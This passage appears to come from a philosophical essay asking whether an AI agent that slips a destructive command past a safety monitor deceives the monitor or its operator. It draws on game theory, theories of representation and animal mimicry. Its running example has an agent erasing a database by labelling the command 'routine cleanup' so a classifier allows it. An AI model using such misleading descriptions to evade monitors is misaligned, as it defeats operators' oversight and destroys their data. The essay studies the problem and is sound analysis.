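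Without a condition about intention, any product that happened to do better in tests than in ordinary use could count as deceiving its testers. Later litigation over diesel cars illustrates the problem. In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, the High Court in London (Cockerill, 2026) considered claims about roughly 40 alleged defeat devices, none of them said to be the same as Volkswagen's. The owners alleged that about seven detected the test, and that the others simply made emissions controls work better under test conditions than elsewhere, for example by responding to temperature. An official could draw the same false conclusion from a test of any of these cars. But if the engineers chose a setting only to protect the engine in cold weather, it would be strange to say that they deceived the official.

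### When nobody is watching

Treating the operator as the target explains why getting past a monitor so often seems like deception, since somebody usually relies on the monitor. But on this view, nobody is deceived when no one reads the log or when the verdict triggers the action directly. An operator who replaces her reviewers with an automatic rule would therefore make her agent less deceptive, even if the agent behaves as before and the damage is worse because nobody notices it. One can reply that a lie in an unopened letter deceives nobody either. That is a fair point about the word "deceive", but it makes the number of deceptions a poor measure of how dangerous an agent is.

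European vehicle law prohibits defeat devices themselves, with narrow exceptions, whether or not they deceive an official. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) held that a national authority's approval does not exempt a manufacturer from liability for an unlawful device. So approval would not protect the manufacturer even if the authority knew exactly what the device did and therefore had no false belief about it.

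## Whether a classifier has states that can be false

If an AI agent gets a destructive command past a monitor and nobody ever looks at the verdict, the agent doesn't deceive the operator. If it deceives anything, it deceives the monitor, so the monitor must be able to get something wrong. The monitor may not need a mind for that. Some philosophers and computer scientists work with thin beliefs, which are states they attribute to a system solely because of how those states guide its behaviour.

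*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes two approaches to belief, one based on behaviour and the other on internal representations. One can try a simplified version of each on a classifier.

### Acting as if something were true

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) replaces belief with acceptance. An agent accepts a proposition if it acts as though it were certain the proposition is true.

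A structural causal game is a diagram of variables and arrows. Chance variables stand for facts about the world, decision variables for what the agents do, and utility variables for what each agent gets. A solid arrow means that one variable affects another, and a dotted arrow means that an agent sees a variable before it decides. The game also includes probabilities, which the modeller supplies for everything except the decisions. Each agent chooses a policy, a rule that takes it from what it sees to what it does, that gives it the highest expected utility.

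Their main example is a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the army knows which. It defends or retreats, and its opponent sees this and then attacks or holds off. The opponent gets 1 for attacking a weak army or holding off against a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The army gets 2 if it isn't attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

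Suppose the opponent attacks only armies that retreat. A weak army then gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends, as a strong army does. The opponent can't tell from a defence whether the army is weak or strong, but since nine armies in ten are strong, it does best not to attack an army that defends. Neither side can gain by changing its policy alone.

To find out what the opponent accepts, Ward and colleagues redraw the diagram with an extra dotted arrow, so that the opponent can see whether the army is strong. Let $D$ be an agent's actual decision, $D_{\text{true}}$ the decision it would make if it saw that a proposition was true, and $D_{\text{false}}$ the decision it would make if it saw that the proposition was false. The agent accepts the proposition when

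$$D = D_{\text{true}} \quad\text{and}\quad D \neq D_{\text{false}}$$

When the army is weak, the opponent holds off, just as it would if it saw that the army was strong. It would attack if it saw that the army was weak. So it falsely accepts that the army is strong.

The definition of deception has three conditions:

1. The deceiver intends to bring about the target's decision.
2. The target accepts a proposition that is false.
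3. The deceiver does not accept that proposition.

An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for deciding as it did. The test is whether the agent would have decided differently if the effect had been going to happen anyway. A weak army would have retreated if it had been sure that the opponent would not attack, so it defended in order to prevent an attack. The army also meets the third condition, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak, and so its behaviour doesn't show that it accepts being strong.

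The conditions on the deceiver rule out honest accidents. If a submarine crew correctly reports where a minefield is, and noise garbles the message, the crew hasn't deceived anyone. A tennis umpire who mistakenly believes a ball was in, and calls it in, hasn't deceived anyone either.

### A monitor that allows or flags

The agent that erased the customer database fits this scheme quite well. The agent decides how to describe its command, and the monitor decides between "allow" and "flag". Suppose the monitor would allow the command if it saw that the user had authorised it, and flag it if it saw that the user hadn't. By allowing the command, the monitor accepts the proposition "this action is authorised", which is false.

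The agent called the command "routine cleanup" in order to get an "allow" if it would have described the command plainly had an "allow" been certain. It doesn't accept that it had authorisation if it would have behaved the same way whether or not it had it. If both are true, all three conditions hold and the agent deceived the monitor. This holds even if the agent has learned only how the monitor responds and has no representation of the operator, because the first condition concerns only the monitor's decision.

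The result changes if the monitor would give the same verdict either way. Then $D_{\text{true}}$ and $D_{\text{false}}$ are equal, so $D$ can't match one and differ from the other, as acceptance requires. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restating the definition, describes the agent's belief in this case as unidentifiable from its behaviour. Deception requires acceptance, so nobody can deceive such a monitor about whether an action is authorised.

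In the extreme case, the operator has set the threshold so high that the monitor allows everything. It seems right that nobody deceives this monitor, just as nobody deceives a doorman who lets everyone in without looking. But the result also applies to useful monitors. If a monitor checks only whether a command would destroy data, an agent could deceive it about the damage but not about whether the command was authorised. The monitor for Anthropic's coding agent is different, because its verdict was meant to depend on whether the user had consented.

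To apply the test to a real monitor, somebody has to turn "if it saw that the action was unauthorised" into an actual input. With a prompted language model, the operator can add a sentence to the prompt saying that the action was unauthorised. A keyword filter accepts nothing about authorisation, because the same sentence makes no difference to its output unless the sentence contains a forbidden string, and in that case the filter would also flag a sentence that used the same string to confirm the authorisation.

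For a probe, the answer can depend on the threshold. Suppose the operator puts the sentence where the watched model will read it, and the probe's score for the command rises from 0.04 to 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict is still "allow", so the probe doesn't accept that the action is authorised. With a threshold of 0.2, it would. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure of belief may be more precise than an all-or-nothing one, and in this case the choice between them decides whether deception is possible.

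*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* also notes that an agent has no false beliefs about anything it directly observes. A keyword filter that works properly can't falsely accept that a forbidden string is absent, because it directly observes whether the string is present. It could be wrong only about something the text is evidence for.

One objection is that acceptance doesn't distinguish a gamble from a conviction. Someone who leaves her umbrella at home because the chance of rain is only 10% acts just as she would if she knew it would stay dry, and she would take the umbrella if she knew it would rain. So she accepts that it will stay dry, even though she would say it might rain. The opponent in the war game and a monitor whose operator chose a high threshold to avoid interrupting people are in much the same position.

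Ward and colleagues argue that acceptance is still the relevant notion when agents have incentives to influence each other's behaviour. That is plausible from the deceiver's side, since a weak army doesn't care whether its opponent is convinced or only acting on the odds. But ignoring that difference makes acceptance a poor guide to belief in people. The test also gives an odd result within the game, because the army sees its own strength perfectly well and yet, by this test, has no identifiable belief about it.

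### Whether a frozen classifier is an agent

The definition applies only to agents, and a classifier may not be one. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) takes its notion of an agent from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), in which a system is an agent only if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm meets this condition because it would charge a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

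Kenton and colleagues apply this to a thermostat. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room. The thermostat still switches the device on whenever the room is cold, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues take the same view of most policies produced by reinforcement learning, because the policy is frozen after training. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also excludes the thermostat. Its example of adaptation is a robotic gripper that compensates when part of it becomes less responsive.

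One can do the same thing to a monitor by swapping its wires, so that "allow" stops a command and "flag" lets it run. A frozen probe would still score the destructive command 0.04 and return "allow", which would now protect the database by accident. The probe doesn't adapt, so on this account it isn't an agent and has no beliefs that could be false. A prompted language model might be an exception. If the operator explained the new wiring in the prompt and the model swapped its answers, it would have adapted without retraining.

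Counting the probe's developers and training as part of the system would make the probe qualify, but nearly everything else would qualify too. The people who wrote the keyword filter's list would have added another string if they had known what agents were going to type, so the filter and its authors together would have responded to the truth. But when an agent gets past this larger system, the false belief could easily be the authors'. In that case, they are again the target of the deception, and the filter is their instrument.

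Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. If a diagram omits a real decision but includes its direct effects, their procedure labels those effects as decisions. The monitor's verdict may therefore appear as a decision in a diagram that leaves out the developers' choices, but only as a consequence of those choices in a fuller one. Whether anyone deceived the monitor shouldn't depend on which variables the modeller included.

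The other solution is to drop the requirement of agency and keep the test for acceptance. The test for acceptance changes what the monitor sees, whereas the test for agency changes what its verdict does. A frozen text classifier can respond to new information about a command without responding to changes in what its verdict does. The experiments by Sahbane and colleagues offer some precedent. They fixed the target's policy in advance and still credited the target with false beliefs, although that policy was the best reply of a player with aims of its own. A classifier has no utility variable unless somebody adds one to the diagram. Dropping agency seems the better solution, but it gives up the claim that a monitor accepts things in the same sense as a player in a game.

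### Thormann's thermostat

Thormann, who looks for states inside the system, is more generous to thermostats. His draft defines a generalised belief and a generalised desire together, by what the pair does. Put less formally than in the draft, a system has them if it meets two conditions:

1. A belief-like state that $p$ and a desire-like state that $q$ together function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about $q$ if $p$ is the case.
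2. For any such pair, the system could also combine the same desire with a sufficiently different belief, or the same belief with a sufficiently different desire, and each change would function to cause different behaviour.

Here, a state has a function if it exists because a designer intended it to do something, or because doing that was useful in training, learning or some other selection process. A state can fail to perform its function, which is how Thormann allows for false generalised beliefs.

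A thermostat with an adjustable target meets both conditions. It turns the heating on when the measured temperature is below the target, and off otherwise. With the target at 20 degrees, it turns the heating on at a reading of 17 and off at a reading of 22. With the reading at 19, it turns the heating on if the target is 20 and off if the target is 18. If a lamp warms the sensor to 22 degrees in a cold room, the thermostat has the false generalised belief that the room is at 22 degrees.

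For Thormann, the target of strategic deception must gain a false generalised belief or fail to gain a true one. The deceiver must have a generalised desire for that result and a generalised belief that its behaviour will produce it. An AI system that switched on the lamp to produce this result would therefore deceive the thermostat. The thermostat could not deceive anything, because its states concern only temperature, not other systems' beliefs.

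A probe with an adjustable threshold looks similar, with its score as the temperature reading and its threshold as the target. If the score rises from 0.04 to 0.80 while the threshold stays at 0.5, the verdict changes from "allow" to "flag". The verdict also changes if the score stays at 0.04 and the operator lowers the threshold to 0.03. So the probe meets the second condition if a threshold counts as a kind of desire.

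It isn't obvious that the probe's threshold of 0.5 is a target in the way a thermostat's set temperature is. The heating pushes the room towards the set temperature, but nothing the probe does pushes commands towards a score of 0.5. One has to describe the probe's aim differently, for example as "no command with a score of 0.5 or more runs", which blocking brings about.

Now suppose the developers have written 0.5 into the code so the operator can't change it. The score can still vary, but the aim is fixed, so there is no second desire to combine with the same belief. This probe fails the second condition, and on Thormann's definition it has no generalised beliefs and nobody can deceive it.

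It is hard to see why an adjustable threshold should matter to whether a monitor can be deceived. Suppose two companies run the same probe with the same threshold. One sets the threshold with a slider on a settings page that nobody has touched since installation, and the other sets it with a constant in the code. Both monitors compute 0.04 for the destructive command and allow it, and both companies lose their databases. If adjustability matters, the agent deceived only the monitor with the slider.

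A defender can say that requiring flexibility keeps us from crediting a table with beliefs about how many legs are stable, or an animal that always flees at the same call with a belief about a predator. If a system's aim never varies, nothing in its behaviour separates its information from its aim. That is a good reason not to credit the fixed probe with a desire, but a weaker reason to deny that any of its states can be false. A fuel gauge has no adjustable aim either, and it can show a full tank when the tank is empty.

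The distinction between the two probes is also unclear. A programmer can edit the constant, so whether the fixed probe "can" have a different aim depends on who counts as able to change it. And the operator moves the slider for her own reasons, which makes the aim look like hers. The condition works better for language models that take a written policy. The operator can give such a monitor a policy against deleting data, then one against sharing it, and the monitor will reach different verdicts from the same facts about a command. Here the flexibility corresponds to something the monitor does with its information.

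Some philosophers attribute beliefs to a system only if doing so best explains what it does. Thormann also anticipates the objection that a mechanical explanation may be better for a thermostat, and replies that someone who didn't know how the thermostat worked might still be warranted in attributing beliefs and desires to it. But a probe's developers can predict its score exactly from its formula, without mentioning beliefs.

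### The frog and the pellet

The fuel gauge suggests a simpler approach, which is to consider only what a state is for. The philosophers Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander each developed a version of it. Their standard example is a frog that snaps at passing flies. If someone flicks a small lead pellet past the frog, it snaps at that too and swallows it. It is natural to say that something in the frog wrongly represented the pellet as food.

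It is hard to say why the frog's state is wrong when a pellet causes it. If the state simply meant whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or pellet", and the frog would have made no mistake. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this the disjunction problem and traces it to Jerry Fodor. It also arises for classifiers. Harmless commands cause low scores, and so do destructive commands that an agent describes as routine cleanup. If a low score meant whatever causes low scores, no low score could be mistaken.

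On the functional account, the state is supposed to respond to only some of these causes. Frogs have the state because it helped their ancestors catch food, and pellets had nothing to do with that. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) presents the general idea that selection or learning gives a system's states functions they are supposed to perform, which makes it possible for them to misrepresent. On this view, a state must be able to misrepresent in order to represent anything.

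Training may give the parts of a classifier functions, as evolution does for the parts of an organism. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as artificial selection and takes the function of a language model's weights to be their role in minimising the loss, which measures the model's errors during training. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea also allows functions to come from learning and design.

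Swampman is an imaginary duplicate of a person that comes into existence by chance. Because this approach depends on history, its classical versions oddly imply that his states represent nothing. A classifier's counterpart would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained probe's weights exactly. It would give every command the same score as the probe, but its scores would have no meaning. Shea accepts something like this for a newly created Swampman, whose states have no settled content at first. An operator who installed the random file as a monitor could presumably give its scores a function from then on.

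*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) takes the opposite approach and examines whether one can tell what a neuron in a digit classifier represents from its relations to other neurons, without knowing how the network was trained. A digit classifier has ten outputs to compare with one another, while a probe has only one, which leaves much less structure to go on. Someone who found an unlabelled probe might not even know whether a high score was good or bad.

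Whether a state can be false also depends on how it is used. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that function-based theories explain what a state represents within a system already organised to use it, and that they take this organisation for granted. In a monitor, the score is used by whatever compares it with the threshold and then blocks the command or lets it run. If nobody and nothing uses a probe's scores, it is unclear whether they can be false, even if the probe was trained in exactly the same way as one in use.

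### What "safe" means

Suppose, then, that a classifier's low score and its "allow" verdict represent something, and call that state "safe". For the state to be false, it has to have a definite meaning, and there are at least three candidates:

1. The action is harmless.
2. The action resembles the training examples that people labelled harmless, in the respects that the classifier has learned to detect.
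3. The action's score is below the threshold.

The monitor labeled the command that erased the database "safe". If "safe" means that the action is harmless, the label was false, because the command was harmful. If it means that the wording resembles that of harmless examples, the label was true, and this resemblance is why the command got through. If it means that the score is below 0.5, the label was also true, because the command scored 0.04. On the last two readings, then, the agent evaded the monitor even though the monitor's label was true.

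A frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet raises the same question. In Millikan's version, what the frog's state means depends on what the rest of the frog needs from it. The stomach needs food, so the state means something like "food", and the frog is wrong about the pellet. In Neander's version, the meaning depends on which features the frog's visual system has the function of responding to. The state then means something like "small, dark and moving", which is true of the pellet. Applied to a monitor, Neander's approach favours reading the state as being about resemblance, while Millikan's favours harmlessness, since letting commands through serves the operator only if they are harmless.

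An example in Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) supports the first reading. A bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. A diagram of the network doesn't help her, because the same program could have sorted people by their politics or favourite films if it had been trained on different data. Cappelen and Dever answer that the score is about creditworthiness because the developers trained SmartCredit on past cases that human assessors had scored for creditworthiness. By the same reasoning, "safe" is about harm because the developers trained the classifier on commands that people had sorted into harmful and harmless.

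This reading also fits how developers treat errors. When developers call the verdict on the database command a false negative, they mean that the command was harmful and the monitor missed it. If "safe" meant only that the command resembled earlier harmless ones, this verdict would be correct, and the developers would have no reason to retrain the classifier.

The trouble is that training rewards agreement with labels, and many different rules can agree with the same labels. The usual training loss is

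$$L(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th training example, $y_i$ is its label, $f$ is the classifier's rule, and $\ell$ measures how far the rule's output is from the label. Suppose that one rule flags every command that destroys the only copy of some data. Another does the same, except that it allows any command described as routine cleanup. The two rules differ only on destructive commands with that description. If the training set contains none, the rules give the same output on every example and have exactly the same loss.

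So the weights' role in minimising the loss can't show which rule the classifier was supposed to learn. Fodor argued similarly that where nearly every small dark moving thing is a fly, natural selection doesn't favour a frog that detects flies over one that detects small dark moving things. The second reading of "safe" is consistent with this limit, since it assigns the classifier only the content that its training supports. It also better predicts how the classifier will treat the next command that an agent calls cleanup.

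Developers also test the classifier on new inputs after training it, and if they find out about the erased database, they can add the command to the training set with the label "harmful". The two rules then have different losses, and further training favours the one that detects harm. But if this later training fixes the meaning of "safe", the verdict could be true of the command in January and become false in February, when somebody updates the training set. It is more natural to say that the verdict was wrong all along because the developers had wanted to detect harm from the start. In that case, the meaning depends on their purposes and not on the loss.

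The meaning of "safe" may also depend on mistakes in the training labels. If the labellers had themselves fallen for "routine cleanup", training would have pushed the classifier to repeat their mistake. "Safe" might then mean "people like these labellers would call this harmless", and a monitor that allowed the database command would again be right. Similarly, SmartCredit's 550 may mean only that an old-fashioned assessor would have given Lucie a low score.

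This reading is especially tempting for reward models, because their training data record which of two answers somebody preferred. If people generally prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model that scores the confident answer higher has represented their preference correctly. It is wrong only if its score was supposed to track the truth, which developers may well have wanted even though they trained it on preferences.

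The third reading needs no theory of training, because the program itself carries out the comparison with the threshold. An operator who changes the threshold can change the verdict on a command without making the command more or less harmful. This doesn't show that "safe" was never about harm, since a threshold can affect when the monitor returns "allow" without affecting what "allow" means. Similarly, a cautious witness and a reckless one can mean the same thing by "that's the man", even though the cautious one needs better evidence before saying it.

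The more serious problem is that on this reading "safe" is almost never false, because only a fault in the comparison itself could make it false, such as a bug that made the program treat 0.7 as less than 0.5. If representation requires the possibility of misrepresentation, such a state represents very little.

A single harmful command can make a verdict of "harmless" false, but it doesn't refute a score of 0.04, which can be read as a 4% chance that the command is harmful. The score would be wrong if far more than 4 in 100 commands with that score were harmful. An agent that always calls its destructive commands cleanup can produce many such commands by itself, so the score can be badly wrong for this agent even if it is accurate for everyone else.

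For a monitor built to stop harmful actions, the first reading is the most reasonable, because it fits what the developers wanted, how they test the monitor and what the operator uses it for. But these are all facts about people. The second reading fits the weights, the training set and the program at least as well as the first does. Anyone who holds that the monitor was wrong about the command, and not just that it failed to serve the operator's purpose, has to accept that its developers and users help determine what its states mean.

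Even a state that is false in this sense may be much less than a belief. Suppose a dishonest seller pours water into a car's fuel tank, so that the float rises and the gauge shows "full". The reading is wrong, and the gauge produced it in the normal way, by moving the needle as the float rose. Most people would say that the seller deceived the buyer, but few would say that he deceived the gauge. Some might say that he fooled it, as they say that a slug fools a vending machine. But the gauge only shows a reading, whereas the monitor acted on its own reading and let the command run.

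## Definitions based on how the target responds

Biologists often define deception by how the target acts, and a monitor, unlike a fuel gauge, acts on its own reading. Defining deception this way makes sense in biology because many of the animals studied may have no beliefs. The standard example is the predatory firefly genus *Photuris*. A male *Photinus* firefly flashes as he flies, and a female of his own species answers from the ground. A *Photuris* female can imitate that answer and eat the male when he comes down to mate.

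Imitation also works on targets without a nervous system. The bacterium that causes strep throat coats itself in hyaluronic acid, which human tissue also contains, and this coating helps it escape immune cells. An immune cell sorts what it encounters into "foreign" and "own", much as a classifier does, and hardly anyone would say that it believes anything.

A response-based definition of deception sets a condition on what the target does rather than on what it believes. If such a definition works for fireflies, it may also work for monitors.

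### Signals, responses and benefits

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), an earlier paper by Kenton and colleagues, adapts a definition that the biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki gave in 2005. On the adapted version, a signal is deceptive when:

1. The receiver registers something, Y, from the sender. Y may be the absence of a signal that the sender withheld.
2. The receiver's response benefits the sender, and would be appropriate if Y meant X.
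3. X is false.

In the firefly example, Y is the flash and X is "a *Photinus* female is ready to mate". Flying down would be appropriate for the male if the flash meant that, and it gets the predator a meal. Kenton and colleagues had human receivers in mind, and chose this definition because it doesn't require establishing what an AI system intends. But it doesn't mention the receiver's beliefs either, so one can try applying it to a monitor.

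The agent described its destructive command as "routine cleanup". A trained text classifier registers this description in the sense that its score depends on it. A keyword filter that finds no forbidden string registers only the absence of such strings. Searcy and Nowicki left withheld signals out of their definition because biologists had mostly applied the idea of deceptive withholding to cooperating animals, whereas most research on animal signals concerns aggression or mate choice. Kenton and colleagues added withheld signals back because people want AI systems to cooperate with them. Under the expanded definition, an agent can deceive a keyword filter by leaving out a word, although on Mahon's view merely keeping a person ignorant isn't deception.

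The requirement of a benefit is meant to separate deception from error. An AI system that sends an untrue signal and gains nothing by it has only made a mistake. Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring the benefit against the system's training objective, such as a higher reward, or against the goal inferred from its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. But a single benefit is a weak test, because an honest mistake can also bring one. An agent that misreads a folder name and honestly calls a destructive command "cleanup" gets the same "allow" and finishes the same task as an agent that has learned to use the word to disguise such commands.

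"Allow" would be an appropriate response if the description meant that the command was harmless. Birch (2019) objects in *Altruistic Deception* that this clause is far too permissive. Fleeing from an alarm call would be appropriate if the call meant that a car full of poachers was coming, but an animal that gives the call when there are no poachers isn't necessarily deceiving anyone. "Allow" would also be appropriate if "routine cleanup" meant that the operator had a backup, or that she wanted the database gone. Ruling out these invented meanings requires knowing what the signal actually means.

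Birch proposed in *Propositional content in signalling systems* (2014) that a signal means what it would indicate at the nearest "separating equilibrium", a stable arrangement in which each situation has its own signal. For "routine cleanup", this is presumably one in which agents use the phrase only for cleanup and describe destructive commands differently. The proposal is harder to apply to a meaningless string that happens to lower a classifier's score, because it isn't obvious what the string would indicate at a separating equilibrium.

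John Maynard Smith and David Harper, also biologists, leave out X. In their definition, which Birch quotes, a signal produces the same response in several circumstances, and receivers usually benefit from that response. Deception can occur if, in another circumstance, the response benefits the sender and harms the receiver. This describes the monitor's behaviour well, since it returns "allow" for "routine cleanup" whether or not the command is destructive. But it is unclear how a wrong verdict harms a classifier. The operator loses her database, and if her loss is the one that matters, the definition again depends on a person, though not on her beliefs.

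### Measuring misinformation

The philosopher Brian Skyrms also avoids asking what a signal means, and asks how it changes probabilities. Artiga and Paternotte (2018), in *Deception: A Functional Account*, give his measure of the information that a signal $m$ carries about a state of the world $q$:

$$I(m,q)=\log_2\frac{P(q\mid m)}{P(q)}$$

The result is positive if the signal raises the probability of $q$, negative if it lowers it, and zero if it makes no difference. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of a state that isn't actual. As Birch explains, these are objective probabilities given the signals the receiver has received, so the receiver doesn't need degrees of belief.

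Suppose that a monitor checks 10,000 commands, of which 500, or 5%, are harmful. Agents describe 2,000 of the commands as routine cleanup, and only 20 of these, or 1%, are harmful. If Y is that description, then for each of the 20 harmful commands it carries

$$\log_2\frac{0.01}{0.05}\approx-2.3\text{ bits}$$

about the command's true state. It also carries log₂(0.99/0.95), or about 0.06 bits, in favour of the false alternative that the command is harmless. On the other 1,980 commands, the same description raises the probability of the truth.

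Skyrms's measure gives a strange result if agents misuse the description more often. Suppose they attach it to 400 of the 500 harmful commands, and still to 1,980 harmless ones. About 17% of the commands with this description are then harmful, so on a harmful command it carries about 1.7 bits in favour of the truth. By this measure, the description no longer misinforms anyone about whether the command is harmful. A receiver that kept learning would come to treat the description as a warning. A frozen classifier keeps giving it low scores and lets through 400 harmful commands instead of 20, so it would be odd to say that the deception has stopped. Taking the probabilities from the classifier's training data avoids this result, but they then describe the commands it learned from, not the ones it is checking.

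Skyrms counts misinformation as deception only if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense, although he thinks the receiver's loss matters little to the definition. Requiring it to be systematic helps rule out deception in the case of the agent that misread a folder name, since the agent made that mistake only once.

### What a signal is for

Artiga and Paternotte reject any requirement about who gains or loses, because people tell white lies that help the listener and sometimes harm the liar. They argue that deception doesn't need a signal either, because a stick insect deceives predators by looking like a twig. On their account, something is deceptive if it misinforms the target and its function is either to cause a misinformative state in the target or to keep the target from acquiring some information. A thing's function here is the effect that explains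 why it exists.

Requiring that a signal have the function of misinforming separates deception from error better than requiring a benefit does. A capuchin monkey that wrongly thinks it has seen a predator misinforms its group by giving an alarm call, but such calls exist because they have often been accurate. The agent that misreads a folder name makes the same kind of error. If training reinforced another agent's habit of calling destructive commands "cleanup" because the monitor then let them through, the habit has the function of misinforming the monitor, even if the agent has no representation of the monitor or the operator.

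*A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (Krstić, 2024) applies this approach to people. To exclude accidents and mistakes, Krstić looks at the function of what people do, not their intentions. A television presenter who wears make-up to look good on screen may never think about misleading viewers about his age, but the make-up works by misleading them, so Krstić counts it as deception. The firefly's flash similarly brings her food by misleading males, though she needn't intend to mislead them. *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* extends the account to people who deceive themselves.

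If Krstić is right, the requirement of intention can be dropped for people as well as for insects and machines. This helps less with the question of whether a monitor without beliefs can be deceived. The presenter's viewers have beliefs, and Krstić's account still requires the target to end up with a false belief or a less accurate degree of confidence.

Birch objects that Artiga and Paternotte's account depends on what "misinformative state" means. If it means a belief-like state, the account covers only animals that have such states, but if it means any internal state that raises the probability of something false, the account covers too much. Suppose a monitor accepts only a few labels, so an agent has to use "admin" both for backups and for deleting old logs. When the agent uses it for a backup, the label raises the probability of a backup, but also that the agent is deleting logs, which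 is false. The agent has told the monitor as much as the labels allow, so it would be unfair to call that deception.

Birch's own definition treats deception as exploitation. A signal is deceptive if the receiver responds to it with a behaviour because that behaviour is beneficial in a different situation, which the signal makes more probable, and not because it is beneficial in the actual one. The sender's strategy must also have survived at least partly because of the effects of the receiver's behaviour.

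Of the definitions considered so far, this one fits a trained classifier best. The classifier gives low scores to commands described as routine cleanup because giving low scores to harmless commands with that description reduced its error in training. Nothing in its training rewarded it for giving low scores to destructive commands. Birch allows this kind of explanation to come from learning as well as natural selection, and developers can check it against the training data without deciding whether the classifier believes or represents anything. Saying that lower error benefits the classifier is a stretch, but lower error does explain its response. However, the condition about probability has the same weakness as Skyrms's measure. If agents misuse the phrase often enough, it no longer makes a command more likely to be harmless, except relative to the training data.

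In Birch's main example, the target benefits. Adult pied babblers, birds of southern Africa, make a purring call when they feed their young, which learn to associate the call with food. After a predator alarm, the adults make the same call without having food, and the fledglings move towards them and away from the danger. Similarly, an agent restoring a corrupted table might have learned to call such jobs "routine cleanup" because the monitor would otherwise wrongly flag them as deletions. The monitor lets the agent work, which keeps the operator's data safe. Birch's definition can include this case, but definitions that require a loss exclude it. Kenton and colleagues also count white lies as deceptive, because they want to know whether an AI system's statements are true even when a false one helps. An operator has a further reason to agree with them, because an agent that can get past her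 monitor to save a table can also get past it to erase one.

### Mimics and half-truths

Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, answer Birch by specifying what happens in the target. On their account, a trait mimics a model if its function is to cause the same representational state in the target that the model would cause, by being a partial copy of the model. The trait is deceptive if it has the function of causing that state with false content. A stick insect's appearance, for example, has the function of making a bird represent a twig where there is none.

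A mimic only has to resemble the thing it copies closely enough to get the response it needs from the receiver. The spider-tailed viper's tail looks only roughly like a spider, but that is enough to lure birds. The thing copied doesn't have to exist either, since some caterpillars look like a snake but not like any particular species. An agent can therefore mimic an honest description that no honest agent has ever written.

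Artiga and Paternotte respond to the problem of the "admin" label by arguing that such signals hide part of the truth without producing anything false. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant. A bird that sees one can't tell which it is, but it doesn't have to represent a monarch as a viceroy. For the same reason, they now exclude cases in which the target only fails to acquire a true representation. So an animal that blends into its background deceives a predator only if the predator has, or keeps, a state with content like "no prey here". A keyword filter that finds no match would also need such a state to be deceived.

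Fallis and Lewis (2021), in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, raise a puzzle about mimicry. When the male firefly sees the flash, he learns that it came from either a real female or a mimic, which is true. Suppose that before the flash there was a 90% probability that no female was there, an 8% probability that a *Photinus* female was there and a 2% probability that a predator was. After the flash, these become 0%, 80% and 20%. If a predator is in fact there, the flash has made the truth ten times more probable, so it is hard to say how it misled him. According to Birch, an earlier definition by Fallis and Lewis, on which deceptive signals reduce accuracy, implied that this flash isn't deceptive. Their 2021 paper proposes a new account of what signals mean, on which the flash does mislead the male.

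This is the disjunction problem again. By the same reasoning, an agent that gets past a monitor by calling its command "cleanup" would not count as deceiving it. Artiga and Paternotte agree that a usable account of content must rule out such either-or meanings, and they would accept an account from game theory or from theories about the functions of internal states.

Artiga and Paternotte think that deception involves making the receiver misrepresent the world, and they criticise game-theoretic definitions for leaving this out. Their definition doesn't require concepts or sophisticated cognition, but a classifier qualifies only if its low score can be false. This makes the definition less useful to someone who wants to avoid the question of what goes on inside a monitor. Artiga and Paternotte consider a similar problem about bacteria, which communicate but may not represent anything. They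 reply that bacteria either have some minimal cognition, and so can be deceived, or only seem to be deceived because the exchange has other typical features of deception, such as harm to the receiver. The same two answers are available for a classifier and for the immune cell.

### The receiver's belief in the 2025 survey

The survey *AI Deception* takes its definition from this biological tradition and applies it to automated receivers. It lists humans, evaluation systems and other AI agents as possible receivers. Its formal definition, however, has the receiver form a belief, $X_t$, after getting the signal $Y_t$, and then take an action, $A_t$. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

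1. The action brings the sender an actual or potential gain.
2. The action is a rational response to the receiver's belief, on some model of limited rationality.
3. The receiver's belief doesn't match the sender's belief, whether or not it is false.

The survey compares the beliefs of both sides. Its examples of an evaluation system as the receiver include CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an AI player collected points without finishing the race. The scoring program added up the points correctly, and it is hard to find a belief in the program to which the score was a rational response.

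The third condition also differs from the survey's informal descriptions, which refer to false or incorrect beliefs. Suppose an agent tells a monitor that a command is harmless, but believes that it will erase the only copy of a database. In fact there is a backup, so the command is harmless. If the monitor can have beliefs and comes to believe that the command is harmless, its belief is true but doesn't match what the agent believes. If the agent gains from the monitor's verdict, it has deceived the monitor under the formal definition but has only tried to under the informal descriptions.

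The obvious repair is to replace belief with acceptance, Ward and colleagues' behavioural substitute for it. Letting $X_t$ instead be whatever would make the action appropriate leads back to Searcy and Nowicki's definition and Birch's poacher example.

### Changed compared with what

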